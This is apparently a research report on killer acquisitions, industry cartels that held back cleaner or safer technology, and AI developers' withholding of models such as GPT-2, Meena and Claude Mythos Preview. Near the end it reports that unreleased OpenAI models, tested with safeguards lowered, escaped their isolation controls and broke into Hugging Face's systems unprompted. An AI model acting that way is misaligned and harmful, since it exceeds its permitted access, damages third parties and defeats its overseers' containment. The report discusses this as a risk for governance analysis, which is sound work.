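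A purchased project counted as overlapping if the buyer already had a drug or project that treated the same condition through the same biological mechanism. For example, two blood-pressure drugs that both block calcium channels overlap, but two that work in different ways do not. The definition is narrow because drugs with different mechanisms may suit different patients or work well together, in which case the buyer has no reason to end one of them. About 23% of the purchased projects overlapped.

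Companies rarely announce when they give up on a drug. Only 14% of the projects had a reported termination, although earlier research implies that more than 80% of drugs fail. Cunningham and colleagues therefore treated a lack of recorded activity as a sign that work had stopped. They compared overlapping purchases with other purchases and with projects nobody bought, before and after each sale. They also adjusted for lasting differences between projects and for how quickly similar drugs usually progress at the same age.

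In an average year, 19.9% of projects had some recorded development. After a sale, the adjusted rate was 17.5% for projects whose buyer had no overlapping drug and 13.4%, or 23.4% lower, for those whose buyer had one. In the three years before a sale, development had proceeded at about the same pace in both groups.

Buyers were ending overlapping projects rather than just slowing them down. About 71% of the non-overlapping projects they bought had no further development, and the share was 14.9 percentage points higher for overlapping projects. Among projects that did continue, overlap made no significant difference to later development.

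The gap appeared mainly where the buyer had substantial profits to protect. In markets with few competing drugs, overlapping projects were 36% less likely to continue than other acquired projects, while more crowded markets showed no significant gap. The buyer's patents seemed to matter too. A company whose own drug will face generic copies within five years will soon lose much of that drug's profit anyway, so it gains little by ending a rival project. Overlapping projects survived more often in such cases, but only in one of two versions of the analysis, and the sample was small.

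### How a gap becomes a percentage

The estimate that 5.3% to 7.4% of acquisitions are killers comes from a short calculation:

1. Assume that overlapping purchases are of two kinds. Killers never develop the project, and ordinary buyers develop it at the same 17.5% rate as buyers with no overlap.
2. If killers make up a share n of overlapping purchases, then 13.4% = n × 0 + (1 − n) × 17.5%, which gives n = 23.4%.
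3. Overlapping purchases are 22.7% of all purchases, so killers are 0.234 × 0.227, or 5.3%, of the total.
4. With 856 acquisitions a year, that is about 46 killers.

If we instead assume that ordinary buyers would have developed projects at the same 19.9% rate as projects nobody bought, n, the share of overlapping acquisitions that are killer acquisitions, rises to about 33%. Killer acquisitions then make up 7.4% of all acquisitions, or 63 a year.

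Cunningham and colleagues describe these figures as conservative, because some buyers who intend to end a project may let it continue for a while, and because overlapping buyers ought to be better at developing similar drugs. But they also give a lower estimate of 29 a year, or 3.4%, based only on projects that stopped for good. The statistical uncertainty is larger than any of these differences. The gap of 4.1 percentage points has a standard error of 1.9, so a 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.5% to 10% of acquisitions, even if the other numbers in the calculation are exact.

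The number of medicines lost is smaller than the number of deals. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that about 13 more projects would have continued each year if the overlapping projects that were bought had developed at the same rate as projects that weren't. Many of those 13 would have failed later.

### Deals priced to avoid review

American companies have to notify the competition authorities before completing a large acquisition. For a typical drug start-up, the threshold was in practice $200 million in 2000, and it has been adjusted every year since. Purchases of projects that overlapped with the buyer's own clustered just below the threshold, but other purchases did not.

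Drugs from deals up to 5% below the threshold also did worse than those from deals up to 5% above it. Only 1.8% reached the market, compared with 9.1% of those above it, and buyers discontinued 94.6%, compared with 83.3%. The pattern did not appear around an invented threshold of $150 million. The groups are small, though, and the 1.8% could be a single drug out of 56.

The clustering is good evidence that buyers wanted to avoid review, but a company that intended to develop the drug might want that too, since a review takes time and could block the deal. The low launch rate suggests that some of these buyers meant to end the project.

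### Innocent reasons to end a project

A buyer might drop a drug for reasons that have nothing to do with competition. Cunningham and colleagues tested four of them:

| Innocent explanation | What they checked | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer kept only the best of the start-up's projects | Start-ups with a single project | The gap was larger, not smaller |
| The buyer wanted the technology | Whether its later drugs resembled the purchased one chemically or cited its patents | No increase in either |
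| The buyer wanted the staff | Where the start-up's inventors went | Only 22% joined the buyer, and they then filed about 30% fewer patents |
| The project was already failing | Development before the sale, and the price paid | No earlier decline and no discount |

These tests make the innocent explanations less likely, but the first test does not rule them all out. Even if a start-up had only one project to sell, a buyer with an overlapping drug can compare that project with its own and drop the weaker one. That may be a sensible use of research money, but it leaves patients with one potential drug where two companies might have developed two.

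Jason Albert, an economist at a consultancy, raises a related objection in EI's *"Killer Acquisitions" in the Pharmaceutical Industry*. A company that already knows the biology may simply recognise a hopeless drug sooner. It would then stop work earlier than other buyers but bring just as many drugs to market. Launch figures would test this better than yearly activity, but Cunningham and colleagues give them only for the small groups around the review threshold. Albert also doubts their definition of overlap. Patients may switch between antidepressants with different mechanisms, while a pill and an injection with the same mechanism may not compete. Even so, he calls the evidence "strong suggestive, but not definitive", which seems fair.

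Barnett (2024), in *"Killer Acquisitions" Reexamined*, is more worried about how regulators have used the finding. He argues that they have built a general policy on ambiguous evidence from a small part of one industry. Between 2004 and 2019, 92% of successful exits by venture-backed American start-ups were sales to other companies, so rules that make such sales harder could discourage people from funding start-ups. He also notes that yearly venture investment in the United States grew from about $23 billion to $133 billion between 2005 and 2019, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that large companies were suppressing start-ups in general. But this growth is weak evidence about whether particular buyers ended particular projects, and investors can profit from a start-up whose product never appears.

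Buccirossi, Marrazzo and colleagues (2024) looked at individual deals instead of averages in *Ex-post evaluation*, a study paid for by the European Commission. They collected 6,315 drug-industry transactions from 2014 to 2018, including licences and research agreements as well as takeovers. They could identify the drugs involved in 3,193 of these, and in 240 of those the parties had closely overlapping drugs or projects. They then removed cases with an apparent technical or safety reason for stopping development and checked about half of the rest by hand, which left 89 deals that deserved further scrutiny.

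Buccirossi and colleagues could not confirm that any of the 89 deals was a killer acquisition, because public sources seldom show how closely two drugs compete or why a company lost interest. The internal documents that would settle the matter are not public. Only about 3.4 of these deals a year were mergers or acquisitions, whereas Cunningham and colleagues estimated 46 to 63 killer acquisitions a year. Part of the difference arises because Buccirossi and colleagues left out projects that had not reached clinical trials and lacked information on almost half of the deals. The gap is still a reason to treat the higher estimates with caution.

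### Questcor and Synacthen

The best-documented single case concerns Acthar, a hormone drug for infantile spasms, a rare seizure disorder in babies. Questcor sold Acthar, the only drug of its kind in the United States. According to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the price of a vial rose from $40 in 2001 to more than $34,000 by the 2017 settlement. Doctors in Europe and Canada used a synthetic alternative, Synacthen Depot, at a fraction of the price.

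In June 2013 Questcor bought the American rights to Synacthen from the Swiss company Novartis. The FTC alleged that Questcor had outbid several companies that planned to develop the drug and sell it at a large discount to Acthar. Cunningham and colleagues say that Questcor then did not develop Synacthen.

Questcor's new owner, Mallinckrodt, settled with the FTC and five states in 2017, so no court ruled on the allegations. It agreed to pay $100 million and to license Synacthen to another company, which could seek approval for the drug to treat infantile spasms and a kidney disease. Mallinckrodt did not admit wrongdoing, according to American Pharmaceutical Review's *Mallinckrodt and FTC Resolve Questcor Matter*.

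The evidence is strong on most of the five tests for suppression. Synacthen was in regular use abroad and much cheaper. The other bids are especially useful evidence because companies that had studied the drug were willing to pay for the right to sell it, which makes ordinary commercial failure an unlikely explanation. The evidence of motive is the FTC's allegation that Questcor had consistently seen Synacthen as a threat, which is plausible but less direct than the lamp makers' letters.

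The $100 million settlement may not have deterred anyone. BioWorld reports that Mallinckrodt paid $5.6 billion for Questcor in 2014 and that Acthar was the centrepiece of the deal. The settlement was less than 2% of that price. By the time another company could start work on Synacthen, Questcor and its successor had kept it off the American market for more than three years, and the drug still needed approval.

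Regulators have an easier job when they learn of a deal before it closes. In 2009 the FTC challenged Thoratec's $282 million attempt to buy HeartWare. Thoratec was the only American seller of a type of implanted heart pump, and HeartWare was running clinical trials of a competing device.

### Why technology companies close what they buy

Large technology companies buy far more start-ups than they are accused of killing, and most of the acquired products disappear, at least under their original names. In *Mergers in the digital economy*, Gautier and Lamesch (2021) examined all 175 acquisitions they could find by Google, Amazon, Facebook, Apple and Microsoft from 2015 to 2017. At least 60% of the products were no longer available or maintained under those names, most of them within a year. The share ranged from 50% at Microsoft to 79% at Apple.

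This figure is much weaker evidence of killing than it looks, because under this definition a product counts as discontinued even if the buyer has built all of it into something else. Programmers can move to a new project within weeks, and a company can copy useful code into its own software, so a buyer that closes an app may have kept everything it wanted. A buyer that stops a drug project has usually thrown away most of what it paid for, since the patents and trial results apply to a particular molecule and are of little use for another.

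Gautier and Lamesch found that closures were about 20 percentage points more likely in the buyer's main line of business. That fits the theory of killer acquisitions, but it could also be because a company can make the most use of new staff and code in the business it knows best. They say they could not separate the two explanations. Their 2020 working paper, *Mergers in the Digital Economy*, had reported one possible killer acquisition among the 175 deals. Digital Regulation Platform's *M&A activity of the main digital platform providers* identifies it as Facebook's purchase of Masquerade, which made a selfie app. The published article drops the claim and lists Masquerade's product as still running.

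Bottan and Gautier (2025), in *Tech Giants and Startup Acquisitions*, used finer categories for 327 deals by the same five companies from 2015 to 2021:

| What became of the product by January 2025 | Share of deals |
|---|---|
| Still offered under its own name and website | 19% |
| Built into one of the buyer's products | 12% |
| No longer active, with no announcement found | 48% |
| Closed by an announcement | 13% |
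| Unknown | 9% |

Microsoft bought Peer5, which made tools for streaming video efficiently, and built it into its own video service. Google absorbed Eyefluence's staff and technology into its work on virtual reality, and Eyefluence stopped operating as a separate company. Apple's purchase of Fleetsmith, which helped businesses manage their Apple devices, looks more like a killer acquisition. Two years after buying it, Apple closed the service and suggested that customers switch to alternatives, including a similar Apple service. Even in this case, Apple may have reused some of the technology.

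To find likely killer acquisitions, Bottan and Gautier looked for products that the buyer had publicly shut down soon after the purchase while offering something similar itself. Nine deals met all three conditions if "soon" means the same calendar year or the next. Bottan and Gautier warn that some of these start-ups would have failed anyway. The screen also misses Fleetsmith, which was shut down too late to count, and any product that a buyer ended quietly. Such products could account for some of the 48%.

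A company can also remove a competitor by buying it and keeping its product running. Facebook did this with Instagram and WhatsApp, and no longer had to compete with either.

### How common it is

The three main counts measure different things, but all of them suggest a minority practice:

| Study | Deals | Possible killers | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues | 856 a year | 3.4–7.4% | Inferred from average rates of development |
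| Buccirossi and colleagues | 3,193 | 2.8% | Overlapping drugs, with no apparent technical reason for stopping |
| Bottan and Gautier | 327 | 2.8% | Quick, announced closure, with a similar product in-house |

Most of these deals gave the buyer no reason to end the acquired project, because the two companies' products did not compete. Among drug purchases where the products overlapped, the share of killer acquisitions was much higher, at about a quarter to a third on the main estimates by Cunningham and colleagues. Such acquisitions are concentrated where the buyer owns the main existing product and the start-up has one of the few close substitutes. Questcor was in this position, and it had to win only one auction to buy the substitute.

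### Buying an AI capability to remove it

A leading AI developer might try the same thing, either to protect its sales or because it thought a start-up's model was dangerous. It would be much less likely to succeed than Questcor because, as in the earlier buyout example, there would probably be too many independent inventors to pay off. It also couldn't buy back an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

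Staff departures would also make it harder to end an AI start-up's project by buying the company. In the drug data, 78% of the inventors went somewhere other than the buyer. The buyer still holds the patent on a molecule after the chemists leave, but AI researchers who leave may remember most of what they need to rebuild a method.

The buyer would also be paying to remove a threat to its competitors. Cunningham and colleagues show that when several incumbents could buy a threatening start-up, each therefore has an incentive to wait for another to do it. In their model, if the incumbents are equally capable, the one that buys the start-up to end its project is the one with the closest product, because it has the most to lose.

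A purchase could suppress a capability for a while if the capability depended on something scarce, such as an unusual set of data or a small team that agreed to stay. But the technology companies' record suggests that the buyer would be more likely to use what it bought than to shut it down, so the company would still have the capability after taking it off the market. A developer that bought a dangerous model for safety reasons would therefore have to let someone check that it had shut the model down.

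Merger records might not reveal the deal. Most of the 89 suspect drug deals were licences or research agreements, and an AI developer could similarly take an exclusive licence to a start-up's technology and hire its researchers without buying the company.

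## Agreements among rivals to hold back a technology or practice

A company that cannot buy a rival's technology may be able to agree with the rival that neither will use it. The Phoebus cartel did this with long-life bulbs, but that agreement did not affect anyone's safety. Six other cases are closer to what AI developers are discussing because each involved a danger to the public. In three of them, car makers held back equipment or information that could have made cars cleaner. In the other three, sellers of spirits, cigarettes and synthetic DNA publicly agreed, or offered, to limit something that might do harm.

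### Pollution controls on American cars

By the early 1950s it was clear that cars contributed to air pollution, and the US government encouraged car makers to work together on a remedy. In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, alleging that they had used this cooperation to delay a remedy. According to Time's *Autos*, the department also named seven smaller manufacturers as co-conspirators but did not sue them.

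Fifteen states described the alleged scheme in more detail in the State of Washington's *Motion for Leave to File Complaint and Complaint* (1970). They said that from 1953 the companies had agreed not to compete over pollution controls, on these terms:

- They would install new equipment only on a date that they had all accepted.
- They would share their patents under a licence signed in July 1955.
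- They would assess outsiders' patents jointly, and if one company obtained a licence from an outsider, the others had to be offered equally good terms.
- They would limit publicity about their research.

These terms removed most of a company's reasons to try harder than its rivals. A company that invented a better device would have to share the patent, and could not install the device first or boast about it.

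The clearest example involves a device that feeds unburned gases from the crankcase back into the engine. General Motors had developed it, and it cost the buyer only $5 to $10. The states alleged that the companies could have fitted it nationwide on 1962 models and that some were willing to, but that in 1961 they agreed to wait until the 1963 models outside California.

Companies outside the car industry made it harder for car makers to delay exhaust controls. In 1964 California approved four devices from such companies and required new cars to have one from 1966, as Commercial Motor's *Exhaust-purifiers to be Compulsory in California* reported. The devices' four manufacturers had spent some $20 million on them, according to Time. The Justice Department alleged that car executives had called it "technologically impossible" to fit such controls to all 1966 models, and that the car makers fitted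 them only because the outside companies had succeeded. Those companies ended the delay but did not win the market, because the car makers then used their own designs.

The benefit to the car makers is not obvious. In *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (1976), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reasoned that the makers would have passed the cost of the devices on to buyers, so their only financial gain was the extra sales from slightly cheaper cars. That seems a small reward for 16 years of coordination. A larger benefit was probably that no company showed regulators what was possible, because once one maker had fitted a device, California could have required it of all of them.

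The allegations never went to trial. According to the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California in *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (1969), a grand jury investigated for 18 months without charging anyone. The companies denied wrongdoing, and Chrysler said the lawsuit would discourage the joint work on pollution that the government wanted. The companies settled in October 1969 through a consent decree, a court order that both sides accept. They promised to end the cooperation but did not admit that it had been illegal. The states' allegations are unproven, but they include specific dates and devices, which makes them more credible than a general complaint about delay.

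The decree lasted longer than the alleged conspiracy. In *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1981), the court blocked an attempt to relax the decree because the Justice Department had not followed the required procedure, which included asking for public comments. The court's *Modified Final Judgment* (1982) still prohibited agreements to delay pollution controls, but allowed joint research. It let government lawyers inspect the companies' records and interview their staff, and it expired in 1987.

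The decree did nothing about cars already on the road. Twenty-two states and several cities and counties asked the courts to make the companies fit those cars with pollution controls, but the Ninth Circuit refused. By then, the states accepted that the car makers were "competing like crazy" on pollution control.

### AdBlue tanks in German diesel cars

Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides, which harm people's lungs. A car can remove most of them by injecting a urea solution, sold as AdBlue, into the exhaust. Removing more of them uses more fluid, so the car needs a bigger tank or more frequent refills. Car makers wanted drivers to refill the tank only at the annual service. If a car travels 20,000 kilometres between services, a 16-litre tank supplies 0.8 litres per 1,000 kilometres, and a 29-litre tank supplies 1.45 litres.

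Between June 2009 and October 2014, Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group (Volkswagen, Audi and Porsche) held regular technical meetings about systems that use AdBlue to clean diesel exhaust. They agreed on tank sizes and on how far a car should travel between AdBlue refills, and shared estimates of how much AdBlue their cars would use. Each could then be confident that the others would not sell a diesel that cleaned its exhaust better than the law required. The European Commission called this extra cleaning "over-fulfilment" in its press release, which CleanTechnica reprinted as *European Commission Fines Car Manufacturers €875 Million For Antitrust Violations*.

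In July 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen about €502 million and BMW about €373 million. Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million because it had reported the cartel. The Commission reduced the fines by 20% because it had never before punished a cartel solely for restricting technical development. It did not pursue the companies for some of their other joint work. Its competition department saw no reason to act against them for standardising the opening of the AdBlue tank, for example, since drivers could then use any bottle or pump (European Commission, *Case AT.40178*, 2021).

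BMW settled but disputed that the talks had done any harm. Its spokesman, Rebstock (2021), in *Antitrust investigation against automotive manufacturers*, said the talks were not secret, their purpose was to make refilling easy for drivers, and BMW's tanks were well above the agreed sizes. If the tanks were that large, BMW didn't follow the limit it helped to set, which would weaken the case that the agreement made BMW's cars dirtier. But that would be little evidence about the other companies' cars.

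The Commission did not decide whether the cars met the legal limit on emissions. *Colluding against Environmental Regulation* (Alé-Chilet, Chen and colleagues, 2024) concluded that most exceeded it. In road tests, diesel cars on the European market emitted an average of three times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, and more than 70% exceeded the limit. The average AdBlue tank held 16 litres, about 13 litres less than the cars needed to comply.

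Each company could have fitted small tanks without an agreement. Alé-Chilet and colleagues explain why the companies made one by treating a company's payoff as its profit from sales minus the penalty it expects for breaking the emissions rules. A smaller tank increases the company's own profit from sales, because each litre of capacity costs about €42 and buyers would pay about €231 to keep the luggage space that a legal tank takes up. But when its rivals also fit smaller tanks, their cars become cheaper and roomier, and it loses sales to them. Considering sales alone, a company would prefer to be the only one with small tanks. The agreement can therefore benefit it only if it reduces the expected penalty by at least as much as the profit it loses to rivals.

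An agreement could lower expected penalties in several ways. The public may blame each company less if they are all caught together. No member has clean cars, which would give it a motive to report the others. A small tank looks less suspicious when competitors' tanks are just as small, and a government may be reluctant to punish an entire industry that employs many of its citizens. Alé-Chilet and colleagues estimate that the agreement reduced the three groups' expected penalties by at least €69 million to €345 million. The same effects might protect leading AI developers that all fell short of a safety rule.

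Car makers and car buyers both gained, but the harm from the extra pollution exceeded those gains by an estimated €1.57 billion to €5.57 billion. The range is wide partly because it is uncertain what the companies would have done without the agreement. The estimates cover both a case in which the whole industry obeys the law and one in which it still breaks it.

### Silence about recycling

In April 2025 the European Commission fined 15 car makers and the European Automobile Manufacturers' Association (ACEA) about €458 million for a cartel over recycling old cars. Mercedes-Benz, formerly Daimler, again reported the cartel and avoided a fine of €35 million, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission fines 15 car manufacturers and ACEA €458 million*. Reuters' *VW, Stellantis and other carmakers hit with US$495mil EU cartel fine* (2025) reported that the cartel ran from May 2002 to September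 2017 and that ACEA organised the meetings.

In a parallel case, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found that the carmakers had agreed not to advertise that their cars were more recyclable than the law required (*Anti-competitive conduct in relation to vehicle recycling and advertising of recycling-related features*, 2025). From 2007 they also agreed not to advertise how much recycled material their new cars contained. Under a separate agreement, which lasted from 2004 to 2018, they refused to pay the businesses that dismantled old cars. British fines came to more than £77 million, according to Slaughter and May's *Competition and Regulatory Newsletter* (2025).

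Under the advertising agreement, carmakers could still build a more recyclable car, but they lost a commercial reason to do so because they could not tell buyers about it. AI developers could similarly weaken one another's interest in safety by agreeing not to advertise their models as safer than a competitor's.

### Spirits on American radio and television

American distillers kept their advertisements off radio from 1936 and off television from 1948, although no law required them to. Frank Coleman, an official of their trade association, the Distilled Spirits Council, later called the ban "sort of an early version of corporate social responsibility", as Minnick reported in *Did You Know Liquor Ads Were Once Banned?*. The original motive is uncertain because no documented history explains the ban, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Furor Brewing Over Seagram Plan for More TV Liquor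 Ads*.

The ban probably did the distillers little harm at first. When one whisky brand advertises, some of its new customers come from other whisky brands, so if all distillers stay off the air, they save money without losing customers to one another. They can still lose customers to beer and wine, whose makers had accepted no such ban. Brewers spent $626 million on television advertising in 1995, while distillers spent $227.6 million on all advertising, according to distillers' council figures in the Los Angeles Times (1997). By then, sales of spirits had been falling for about 15 years.

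Seagram broke the ban in 1996. It advertised Crown Royal whisky on a cable channel in March and on a Texas television station by June, complaining that the ban penalised spirits while beer and wine faced no limits (Los Angeles Times, *Other News*, 1996). President Clinton asked the industry to keep the ban. Seagram went ahead with more commercials (Los Angeles Times, *Seagram Plans More TV Ads for Whiskey*). On 7 November the council dropped the ban for all its members (Minnesota Daily, *Liquor industry ends era of responsible ads*). A similar British ban ended when a single company, United Distillers, planned a television campaign for Bell's whisky (European Audiovisual Observatory).

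The big American television networks kept refusing the advertisements for several years after the distillers ended their own ban. NBC became the first to accept them, in December 2001, but soon reversed its decision, as the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *NBC ditches plan to run liquor commercials* describes. The networks' refusal did not keep the advertisements off the air, because by then spirits commercials had run on more than 2,000 radio stations and cable programmes.

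### The cigarette makers' offer

In early 1969 the U.S. Federal Communications Commission proposed to ban cigarette advertising on radio and television. That July, Philip Morris chairman Joseph Cullman made the Senate an offer on behalf of all nine American cigarette makers. They would stop broadcast advertising at the end of 1969 if broadcasters agreed, and by September 1970 in any case, according to Time's *Tobacco*.

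The cigarette makers asked for protection from antitrust law in return for ending their broadcast advertising. Broadcasters earned about $225 million a year from these ads and wanted to phase them out over three years. Time reported that if the cigarette makers all left at once, broadcasters might sue them for collusion and claim three times their losses.

Congress responded by banning the advertisements itself, as the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Public Health Cigarette Smoking Act of 1969* describes, and the ban took effect in January 1971. The law solved the companies' legal problem because each was now obeying a statute instead of following an agreement with its rivals. It also covered any new cigarette maker, which a private agreement would not have done.

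The companies may have lost less than they appeared to. Since 1967 the FCC had required stations that carried cigarette advertisements to broadcast a significant number of anti-smoking messages too, and that requirement ended when the advertisements did. The magazine Mother Jones argues that Cullman also expected the ban to keep out new brands, which could hardly establish themselves without television. That would have helped the existing brands, but it does not prove that Cullman made the offer for that reason.

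The question of immunity came up again in 1997, when cigarette makers sought an antitrust exemption as part of a proposed legal settlement. FTC staff calculated that the makers would keep about two-thirds of any extra revenue from closer coordination as excess profit.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Gene-synthesis companies make DNA to order, mostly for researchers. In 2006 a *Guardian* reporter ordered a segment of smallpox DNA and had it delivered to a London flat (Engineering Biology Research Consortium, *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis*, 2022). The companies had an obvious interest in preventing a disaster that customers and governments would blame on all of them.

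Early efforts were fragile. In 2007, one industry group helped set up a way to report suspicious orders to the FBI, but it relied on volunteers and gradually became inactive. Five German companies formed another group that year and agreed that biosecurity was "not an area of competition", according to *Double-Edged DNA* in Issues in Science and Technology.

In November 2009, five of the larger gene synthesis companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. They promised to check every customer, and to check the complete sequence of every gene order against a database of dangerous pathogens (Bionity, *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*, 2009). The US government published its own screening recommendations in 2010 (EBRC, *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Ecosystem*, 2025).

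The consortium had 23 members by 2022. Before joining, a company has to show that it can screen orders, but the consortium does not require another test afterwards. A member that let its screening lapse might therefore go unnoticed.

The consortium also can't stop a customer whom every member turns away from going to a company that doesn't screen, and that company avoids the cost of screening. The consortium's founders estimated that they had about 80% of the world's capacity. A later statement on SynBioBeta gave the same figure for the larger consortium, so it is probably only a rough guess.

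The members give up much less than AI developers would in a slowdown, because they refuse only a few orders and still compete on price, speed and quality for the rest.

### The six cases compared

| Case | Firms | Who gained | How members could check | How long it lasted | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US pollution controls (alleged) | 4 defendants, 7 other makers and a trade association | Car makers, and buyers slightly | New cars showed who had installed a device | 16 years (1953–1969) | Government lawsuit and consent decree |
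| AdBlue tanks | 5 makers in 3 groups | Car makers and diesel buyers | Regular meetings and shared technical data | 5 years (2009–2014) | Reason for stopping unclear; Daimler reported it |
| Recycling claims | 16 makers and ACEA | Car makers | Advertisements were public; ACEA held meetings | 15 years (2002–2017) | Reason for stopping unclear; Mercedes-Benz reported it |
| Spirits advertising | Members of the distillers' council; the number varied | Distillers at first; brewers and winemakers | Anyone could watch or listen | 60 years on radio, 48 on television | Seagram broke it |
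| Cigarette advertising | 9 | Probably the existing cigarette makers | Anyone could watch or listen | Never ran as a private agreement | Congress replaced the offer with a law |
| DNA screening | 5 at first, 23 by 2022 | The public, if screening works | A test on joining, with no required retest | Since 2009 | Still running |

Larger groups did not necessarily find it harder to cooperate. An agreement among sixteen car makers not to advertise about recycling lasted three times as long as an agreement among three car groups to limit the size of their AdBlue tanks. This was probably partly because a forbidden advertisement is easy to spot. AI developers would find a secret training run harder to detect, much as it is hard to check whether a DNA synthesis company still screens its orders.

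Six cases are too few to establish such a pattern, and they are not a fair sample. We know about the two European cartels because a member reported them, and about the American pollution case because the government investigated. Similar cartels may have gone undetected because every member kept quiet. Alé-Chilet and colleagues also point out that authorities seldom prosecute collusion over technology, because it is less clearly defined than price fixing.

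The distillers, cigarette makers and DNA companies, by contrast, acted openly and had reasons to want credit for their restraint. Companies that discussed a restraint but never agreed to it, or agreed and gave up within months, would seldom have announced it. The periods in the table therefore probably overstate how long a typical attempt lasts, although some undiscovered cartels may have lasted longer.

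### Restraint that pays and restraint that costs

The car makers' agreements saved them money, and the public bore most of the harm. DNA companies, by contrast, pay for screening and lose some orders. The distillers' ban saved them money on advertising for decades, but became expensive as customers moved to beer and wine.

Whether companies profit from a restraint affects how long it is likely to last and how far outsiders should trust it. When companies lose money by holding back, they give better evidence of good intentions, or at least of a serious fear of regulation, but they have a reason to leave the agreement when business is bad. Companies that profit from it have a reason to continue even when the public no longer benefits.

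A slowdown among AI developers could do both. Each developer would save on training costs and protect sales of its existing models, but it would give up the revenue from a new model and might lose customers to developers outside the agreement. The companies could be sincere about safety and still profit from the agreement, so higher profits alone would not prove bad faith.

What the companies hold back also matters. The car makers in the AdBlue case limited the equipment that made their products cleaner, whereas a pacing agreement would limit capabilities and leave each developer free to do more safety work. But developers that agreed on a common standard of safety testing might also come to an understanding that nobody needs to exceed it, much as the car makers did with a legal minimum.

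A government can sometimes get the public benefit of such an agreement without letting the companies keep the profit. When cigarette makers sought an antitrust exemption in 1997, the FTC suggested that if Congress wanted higher prices to discourage young smokers, it should consider raising the companies' payments instead of allowing them to collude. A charge on large training runs would similarly slow AI developers while the government collected the money.

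## What AI developers have withheld, alone and together

No government yet charges AI developers for large training runs, so developers have withheld technology only by choice or because officials intervened in a particular case. Usually they have delayed a release by a few months while their staff kept access to the model and research continued. They have paused training less often and for shorter periods.

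### GPT-2 and Google's chatbots

OpenAI made the first well-known decision of this kind in February 2019. It had trained GPT-2, a language model that could write several paragraphs of passable English, and it feared that people would use the full version to mass-produce spam and fake news. It published a paper about the model but released only a small version, with 124 million parameters. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full one, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. OpenAI said at the time that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

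In August 2019 OpenAI reported that it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and that nobody had yet released a full-sized copy. Two days later, two recent graduates of Brown University released one they had trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. Several groups had informally held back, but this stopped working once one newcomer saw no reason to do the same. OpenAI had withheld the trained model but published the method, so anyone with the money could repeat the work.

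Google waited much longer. In January 2020 its researchers described Meena, a chatbot that outperformed rival chatbots in their tests, but the company held it back over concerns about safety and bias. Google demonstrated a successor, LaMDA, in 2021, and in August 2022 it began letting small numbers of people try it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November. Google opened its own chatbot, Bard, to the public in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT's launch and more than three years after describing Meena.

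Google had good reasons for caution. Chatbots made things up, and when Bard got a fact wrong in an advertisement, Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. But a chatbot could also answer questions that people would otherwise have typed into Google's ad-funded search engine, another instance of the replacement effect. Both motives favored delay, so the delay doesn't show which mattered more. Google's quick response to ChatGPT suggests that the main obstacle had not been technical.

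Other companies built similar chatbots while Google waited. Google researchers had published the transformer, the design that ChatGPT uses, in 2017. In April 2020 Facebook released a chatbot that its testers preferred to Google's Meena. Two engineers behind Google's chatbots left in 2021 and founded Character.AI, which opened its chatbot to the public a couple of months before ChatGPT came out.

### Claude Mythos Preview

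In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was much better than earlier models at hacking into computers. Anthropic gave it to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their own software. This gave defenders a head start, which OpenAI's slow release of GPT-2 had not really given anyone.

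Sceptics wondered whether Anthropic had much to withhold. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, but could not tell whether the model was much better in practice at finding them. So Anthropic was withholding a real capability, though perhaps a narrower one than the publicity implied.

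On 9 June, after the public had waited about two months, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model.

The US government then restricted the models further. Anthropic had to suspend Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5 entirely for several weeks to comply with export controls, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers after officials decided it had similar capabilities. These restrictions were binding, unlike the companies' own promises. But Fortune also reported that the administration was working with few rules and little transparency, so outsiders could not easily tell what a company had to do to resume selling a model.

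The officials' judgement of GPT-5.6 also suggests that Anthropic's lead was shorter than seven months. A trend averages over many models, so the closest rival may be well ahead of it.

| Model held back | Time until a rival matched it | Time until its developer released it or a successor |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (February 2019) | About 6 months | Just under 9 months |
| Meena (January 2020) | About 3 months, by Facebook's tests | 38 months, as Bard |
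| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Under 4 months, by officials' judgement | 2 months, as Fable 5 with safeguards |

Rivals needed half a year or less in each case. Google, the only one of the three with a large older business to protect, was also the only one that held back for years. Three cases can't establish a rule, but they fit the theory that a developer with close competitors cannot keep a capability off the market for long.

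Restricting a model's release mainly protects the public from people who would misuse it. It does much less to prevent harm the model causes while its own developer is using it. Partly for this reason, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers unreleased models and includes a review that takes place before staff start using a new model. Anthropic argues there that misaligned models are more likely to cause a catastrophe through use inside the company than through customers' use.

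In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of unreleased models with some safeguards turned down. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. Keeping the models off the market did not prevent the break-in, because it happened during testing.

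### Removing a skill from an open-weight model

A company that sells access to a model can restrict or withdraw that access. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, publishes its models' weights, so it has to decide what to leave out before anyone downloads them. It removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026.

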